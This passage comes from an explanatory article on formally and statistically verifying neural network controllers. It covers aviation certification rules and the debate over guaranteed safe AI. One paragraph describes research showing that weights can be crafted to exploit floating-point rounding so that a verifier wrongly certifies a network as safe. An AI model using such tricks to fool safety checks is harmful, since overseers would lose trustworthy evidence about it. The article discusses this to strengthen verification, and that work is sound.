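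Splitting needs a simulator that can save its state and continue with new random events. In a deterministic game, all copies of a saved state would do the same thing. Splitting also needs a good measure of progress towards failure. For the braking car, distance alone would be a poor measure, because a slow car 8 m from the obstacle can be safer than a fast one at 12 m.

Both methods produce estimates, which become guaranteed upper bounds only under further conditions, such as a limit on the weights. The survey by Marzari and colleagues still lists the probability of rare events over long horizons as an open challenge.

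### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing is instead meant to find a likely way for the system to fail. Its developers first applied it to ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. A second agent controls disturbances, such as sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles, and learns by reinforcement learning or tree search to make the policy under test fail. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, the agent receives a large penalty, which is smaller the closer the system came to failing. The step rewards sum to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the agent maximizes its total reward by finding the most likely failure.

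For the robot at 10 m, the most likely failure is ten steps straight towards the edge, with a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The total probability of falling is 58 times as high because the robot can also fall along many longer paths. The most likely failure can help an engineer understand what goes wrong, but its probability is not an upper bound on the risk.

A failure found by search needs no statistical guarantee, because anyone can replay the run to confirm it. But if the search finds no failures, engineers cannot use its number of runs in the zero-failure formula, because the search chose the disturbances instead of drawing them at random. Engineers can combine the two methods by searching for failures, repairing the policy, freezing its weights and then running the random test.

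### Sampling starts and proving the rest

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combine sampling with worst-case proofs. They assume that engineers can sample a vehicle's starting states but do not know how often each kind of lighting or road surface will occur. The equations of motion are known, and a trained image generator replaces the camera. The method has four steps:

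1. Draw N random starting states.
2. For each one, use alpha-beta-CROWN to try to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane for K steps, whatever values the generator's latent variables take.
3. Calculate the share of starts for which the proof succeeds.
4. Subtract √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

With confidence 1 − δ, the result is a lower bound on the probability that a random starting state is safe. The probability is over starting states only, and for each one the proof covers every image sequence the generator can produce.

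Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts to test controllers for a taxiing aircraft in X-Plane, a car in the simulator CARLA and a real one-tenth-scale car. They had trained the controllers to keep the computed bounds narrow, which raised the guaranteed probability well above that of three comparison methods. But even if all 2,000 proofs succeeded, this formula would guarantee only 96.4 per cent at 99 per cent confidence, compared with 99.77 per cent for the zero-failure formula. To guarantee 99.9 per cent, it would need about 2.6 million successful proofs, while the zero-failure formula needs 4,603.

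The guarantee also assumes that every real image is within a fixed distance of one that the generator can produce. Ma and colleagues do not prove this. For the real car, they adapted the generator from CARLA with only 400 labelled photographs, and the controllers' input is a greyscale image of just 8 by 16 pixels.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction, without an image generator, to bound the error in a network's estimate of the state. It then adds this error bound to a reachability analysis with known dynamics. The resulting probability is over random starting states and noise, so it does not cover the worst case for each starting state, as the method of Ma and colleagues does.

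### Sampling inside the network

Random samples can also speed up linear bound propagation, which verifies a single decision using limits on each neuron's input. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate these limits instead of proving them. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the set X and records each neuron's lowest and highest values. Because the true extremes may lie slightly further out, it adds a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. Ordinary bound propagation then uses the estimated limits.

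In a small example, the network's true output ranges from −33.0 to 18.9. Ordinary linear bounds give −42 to 24.3, and PT-LiRPA gives −34.9 to 24.3.

For a network with m neurons and an error probability of p for each bound, the paper claims that the bounds hold for any input in X with probability at least 1 − 2mp. This probability is over the verifier's random samples, not the situations an agent meets. The claim relies on an assumption from extreme value theory about how the most extreme samples are distributed. A version without the margin doesn't need this assumption, but its bounds may fail on a small share of X.

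Marzari and colleagues added PT-LiRPA to alpha-beta-CROWN and tested it on problems from earlier VNN-COMP competitions, with 350,000 samples and a stated confidence of at least 99 per cent.

| Benchmark | Problems | Found safe, ordinary | Found safe, PT-LiRPA | Time, ordinary | Time, PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one property | 45 | 42 | 42 | 26 s | 16 s |
| CIFAR images with altered brightness | 72 | 69 | 71 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
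| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA left no problem undecided, but nobody has confirmed its eight additional "safe" verdicts, because the ordinary verifier ran out of time on those problems. The paper gives the loss of confidence as 0.01 per cent, although a threshold of 99 per cent allows a loss of up to 1 per cent. Branch and bound repeats the sampling each time it splits a problem, so the chance of an error can add up, and the formula 1 − 2mp does not account for this.

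### Do such bounds count as verification?

Some researchers use the word "verification" for statistical bounds. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) calls its conformal test of a controller "formal verification", and the survey by Marzari and colleagues treats probabilistic methods as one of two main approaches to verifying policies. Like worst-case proofs, the bounds are theorems with stated assumptions, and they apply to simulators that no exact method can handle. An Atari game with sticky actions has far too many traces to run them all, but 4,603 five-minute episodes contain only 83 million frames. The fastest version of the emulator can produce that many in under four minutes, not counting the time to run the network.

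According to the PT-LiRPA paper, a worst-case verifier rejects a whole region if it contains a single bad input, however unlikely that input is. In a random environment, even an exact analysis often yields a probability.

The objection to a statistical bound is that it permits failures that a worst-case proof would exclude. A policy that always crashes from one particular start can pass any random test if that start is rare enough. An attacker who can choose the start will choose that one, so its rarity offers no protection. Even without an attacker, small risks add up over many trips. If a fleet makes a million trips a day and each fails with a probability just under 1 in 1,000, almost 1,000 trips could fail each day.

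A statistical test is also not sound in the usual sense, because its "safe" verdict can be wrong. Calling it verification can therefore confuse readers unless the claim includes the failure probability, the confidence and the distribution of runs. Such a claim can be enough for a warehouse robot that is allowed to drop one parcel in 1,000. A collision avoidance system for thousands of aircraft would need a failure rate too low to establish by plain random testing.

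## From a proof about a model to a claim about the real system

An Atari agent's environment is the emulator itself, so a correct verdict about the emulator needs no further argument to apply to the real system. For a car or an aircraft, the simulator and the equations behind it are approximations, so a verdict about them may not hold for the vehicle. Statistical bounds have the same limitation. After 4,603 safe runs in a simulator, an engineer has evidence about the simulator and needs a separate argument to extend it to the road.

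### How small a modelling error can matter

The braking car has been proved safe for all time. Each second, its distance d to the obstacle falls by its speed v, and the network slows the car by max(0, v − d/4). The proof assumes that the brakes apply the network's output exactly and without delay. The table shows what happens if they apply only 90 per cent of it, or if each command takes effect one second late.

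| Start | Brakes as modelled | 90 per cent braking | One second late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m, 11 m/s | never hits the obstacle | hits it in the tenth second, at 7 cm/s | stops 1 m short |
| 44 m, 11 m/s | never hits the obstacle | hits it in the tenth second, at 9 cm/s | hits it in the fifth second, at 2.75 m/s |

Any loss of braking, even 0.1 per cent, eventually leads to a collision, though the car hits the obstacle only gently. The proof is correct but leaves no margin for error. It depends on the speed never exceeding half the distance. With perfect brakes, the ratio of speed to distance approaches 1/2 but never passes it, whereas with slightly weaker brakes it keeps rising until the speed exceeds the distance.

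The delay causes a bigger problem, and it does so from the starting point that looked safer. From 44 m, the network does not command braking in the first second, so the delayed brakes have no effect for two seconds instead of one.

Engineers can put a measured error into the model and prove safety for the whole range. Suppose tests show that the brakes deliver between 80 and 100 per cent of the braking ordered. The original network can't be proven safe for that range, so we change it to brake whenever the speed exceeds a fifth of the distance. The proof uses the region where v is at most 0.4d. The car covers at most 0.4d in the next second, which leaves at least 0.6d. With 80 per cent braking, its new speed is 0.2v + 0.16d, which is at most 0.24d, or 0.4 times 0.6d. Stronger braking only lowers the speed, and a car slow enough not to brake is well inside the region. The car therefore stays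 in the region even if the strength of the brakes varies from second to second.

The drawback is that the car is more cautious. The new proof also depends on the 80 per cent figure, which comes from a finite number of brake tests, and it still assumes that the brakes act instantly. A proof that uses an error bound for a learned camera model or simulator likewise depends on how that bound was obtained.

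### From the simulator to hardware

A few researchers have tested verified controllers on real machines. In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (2020), Ivanov and colleagues trained a dozen networks by reinforcement learning to steer a small car from laser range readings. Verification could handle about 40 laser beams, while a typical scanner has 1,081. They also describe patterns of faulty laser readings that a controller has to withstand. In real surroundings similar to the model, successful verification was strongly correlated with safe driving. This is encouraging, but the correlation doesn't provide an error bound that a verifier could add to a reachable set.

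Evidence of failure carries over from a model to the real system more easily than a proof of safety does. Akinwande and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which failures found in learned world models also occurred in real systems. An engineer can take a failure found in a simulator to a test track and replay it, and one replay may be enough to show that the real system fails too. An engineer can't check a proof of safety this way, because it covers infinitely many runs. Akinwande and colleagues write that the guarantee from such a proof holds for the real system "to the extent that this model is faithful".

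Some projects therefore gather separate evidence that the simulator is accurate. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin*, do this for a probabilistic simulator of British airspace in which researchers train and test AI air traffic controllers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) focuses on the policy instead. It adapts AMLAS, a method for supervised learning, to build a structured safety argument for a system with a reinforcement learning component. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. In such an argument, a proof about the network can be one piece of evidence, but separate evidence is needed to show that the simulator matches the vehicle.

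### Conditions and harms that nobody wrote down

A proof covers only the conditions in its model, so the proofs with the learned road camera don't cover rain. The usual remedy is to declare the conditions in advance, in what aviation regulators call the operational design domain. It might list visibility, runway types and speeds. The aircraft then needs a way to detect that it has left the domain, and that detector can fail.

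The specification can also omit a harm. For the braking car, the unsafe set contains every state with d at or below 0, so even a touch at 7 cm/s counts as a collision. But the set excludes collisions with the lorry behind, which means a car that stops so abruptly that the lorry hits it still satisfies the property.

Even a requirement that everyone agrees on can be formalised incorrectly. Manganaris and colleagues describe the usual language for formalising requirements, linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Their example is a robot in an office building that must visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

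The conference room rule should read "always (busy implies outside)". Without the brackets, "always" applies only to "busy" under the usual conventions, so the formula restricts the robot only if the room is busy forever, and even then only at the first moment. As long as the room is free at some time, the verifier would correctly prove the formula for a robot that walks in on every meeting, even though that robot breaks the intended rule.

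A related language, signal temporal logic, uses measured quantities and time limits. It also gives each run a score, called robustness, for how far it is from breaking the rule. Suppose the braking car must stay at least 2 m from the obstacle for five seconds. From the worst permitted start, its smallest distance in that time is 4.06 m, so the robustness is 2.06 m. If the real car's distance never differs from the model's by more than 2 m, the real car obeys the rule too. With the late brakes, the difference exceeds 2 m, because a car starting from 40 m ends up 1 m from the obstacle, 3.06 m closer than the model predicts.

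### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most proofs treat the weights and states as real numbers, but computers round them. Single-precision numbers have 24 binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 they can represent only every second whole number. Suppose one layer of the braking network adds 16,777,216 to its output and the next layer subtracts it again. The two steps cancel in real arithmetic, but in single precision a command to brake by 0.9 m/s becomes 0 and a command to brake by 1.1 m/s becomes 2 m/s.

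Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such errors can defeat real verifiers, in two ways:

- For an already trained network, they searched for inputs that contradict a robustness claim made by a complete verifier.
- They constructed architectures and weights that make an incomplete verifier return a wrong result.

The second attack matters most when the company that supplies the network also benefits from a "safe" verdict. With ordinary weights, rounding errors are tiny and can change a decision only where two scores are almost equal. Such inputs would seldom arise by chance, but an attacker can look for them. If a closed-loop proof has no slack, like the first proof for the braking car, even a tiny error can also push a state out of the invariant.

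Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in the verifier's own calculations. A conservative verifier widens every bound by the largest rounding error that could occur. That error depends on the order of the additions, so the bound must cover the order used on the target computer, or every possible order.

Closed-loop tools have adopted only part of this. Akinwande and colleagues recompute every unsafe run in higher precision before reporting it, but they claim no protection against rounding errors in their proofs, so their counterexamples are more reliable than their proofs.

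### What aviation rules ask for

Engineers trace each line of ordinary aircraft software to a requirement, but they can't do this with the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead proposes "learning assurance", in which developers plan and gather evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the data, the training and the resulting model.

Developers need more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. Aircraft functions have assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA says that it will initially accept no supervised learning component at level A or B, and no unsupervised learning component above level D. EASA leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue.

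#### The role of formal methods

That paper describes two uses for formal methods. The first is to check robustness in adverse conditions. EASA calls them promising for this but says they "appear to be limited to local evaluations", meaning small regions around individual inputs. It suggests using optimisation tools such as mixed-integer programming to find inputs that make the model fail, then adding those inputs to the training data.

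That judgement now looks too pessimistic for small networks. Verifiers can determine whether properties of ACAS Xu hold over large continuous regions, and Zangooei and colleagues answered most of their questions over more than half of each input's range. The judgement is still fair for networks that take camera images.

The second job begins after training. Engineers convert the network to another file format, sometimes change its arithmetic, and compile it for the aircraft's computer. EASA wants evidence that these steps preserve the properties established earlier, and expects that this will require specific methods, such as formal ones. Developers must also assess differences in hardware and mathematical libraries between the training computer and the one used for verification, unless they verify the complete model on the target machine. These demands address the rounding problem. The paper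 also warns that graphics processors will need new guidance, partly because their timing can vary from run to run.

#### Learning in flight

The American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are preparing an industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Their presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the draft. The first issue covers only supervised learning that is finished before deployment. Developers can't use the standard if a hazard analysis results in an aircraft level above C.

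The draft is more permissive than EASA's paper on air traffic software. Levels for this software run from 1 (the strictest) to 4, and the draft accepts level 2, which EASA initially excludes.

EASA's process also freezes the model after training and turns its weights into constants. This helps verification because a proof applies to one set of weights. If an aircraft kept learning, each update would invalidate the proof unless the update came with a new proof or a separately verified shield restricted the aircraft's actions.

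In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a June 2027 date for an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

#### Reinforcement learning enters the drafts

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations Based on Criticality and Autonomy* argues that existing rules give developers no adequate way to show compliance for such policies, and proposes its own requirements. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which people may supervise remotely or not at all. The proposal was published on 3 June 2026 and was open for comments until 12 August.

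mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA considers it impossible to verify every behaviour of a learning system exhaustively. The agency aims for bounded uncertainty within declared conditions instead. For systems without a human supervisor, the draft describes an independent oversight system that takes over that role. According to the essay, an AI system that clearly makes flying safer overall could also qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though not where a failure would be catastrophic.

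Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet answered the comments on it. A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), is meant to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

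The EU's AI Act won't close the gap by itself. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the act applies to civil aviation mainly through the sector's own legislation, and its duties for high-risk AI in products start on 2 August 2028.

A neural policy that issued collision avoidance commands on its own would probably exceed level C, so under these documents even a flawless closed-loop proof would not get it approved today.

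### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind to far more capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the braking example these are the equations of motion, the unsafe set and the invariant. The proof can also establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

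Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mathematical proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can only be as good as the model. In his view, the most serious threats involve systems, such as the human body, that are too complex to model and whose present state is too hard to measure.

Confidence in the world model limits what a proof can guarantee about the real system. Suppose a proof bounds the probability of disaster at one in a million if the model is right, and engineers are 99 per cent confident that it is. The proof gives no bound if the model is wrong, so the overall bound is about 1 per cent. A proof a thousand times stronger would leave it at about 1 per cent, and only better evidence about the model can lower it.

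Supporters can answer that a world model only has to include everything that might happen, as the range of 80 to 100 per cent does for the brakes. It doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, so a crude model can still support a valid proof.

This approach works well for brakes but poorly for people. A model in which a pedestrian can step into the road at any moment certainly includes what real pedestrians do, but the only policy that can be proved safe in it is to stay parked. To prove anything useful, engineers have to assume limits on human behaviour, which brings back the doubt about whether the model matches reality. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a model can include everything the real system does and still be narrow enough to prove something useful. Such models often exist for brakes and aircraft motion, but nobody has shown that one exists for a city street,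 let alone for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

A second reply is to restrict the system instead of enlarging the model. Engineers can limit an AI to a narrow task, check its observations against the model's predictions, and hand control to a simple backup when the two disagree. Runtime monitors for certificates already work this way and have the same weakness, which is that the backup needs time to act. EASA's draft takes a similar approach, with declared conditions and independent oversight.

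In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on these ideas, with Dalrymple as its director. The emergency braking study by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett is one of the published results closest to the proposal's design, and Clark Barrett co-authored both papers. The study has a learned world model with a physical meaning, a precise specification and an automatic verifier. But its world contains only one stationary obstacle and a sun that changes height, and the verifier left some starting cells undecided.
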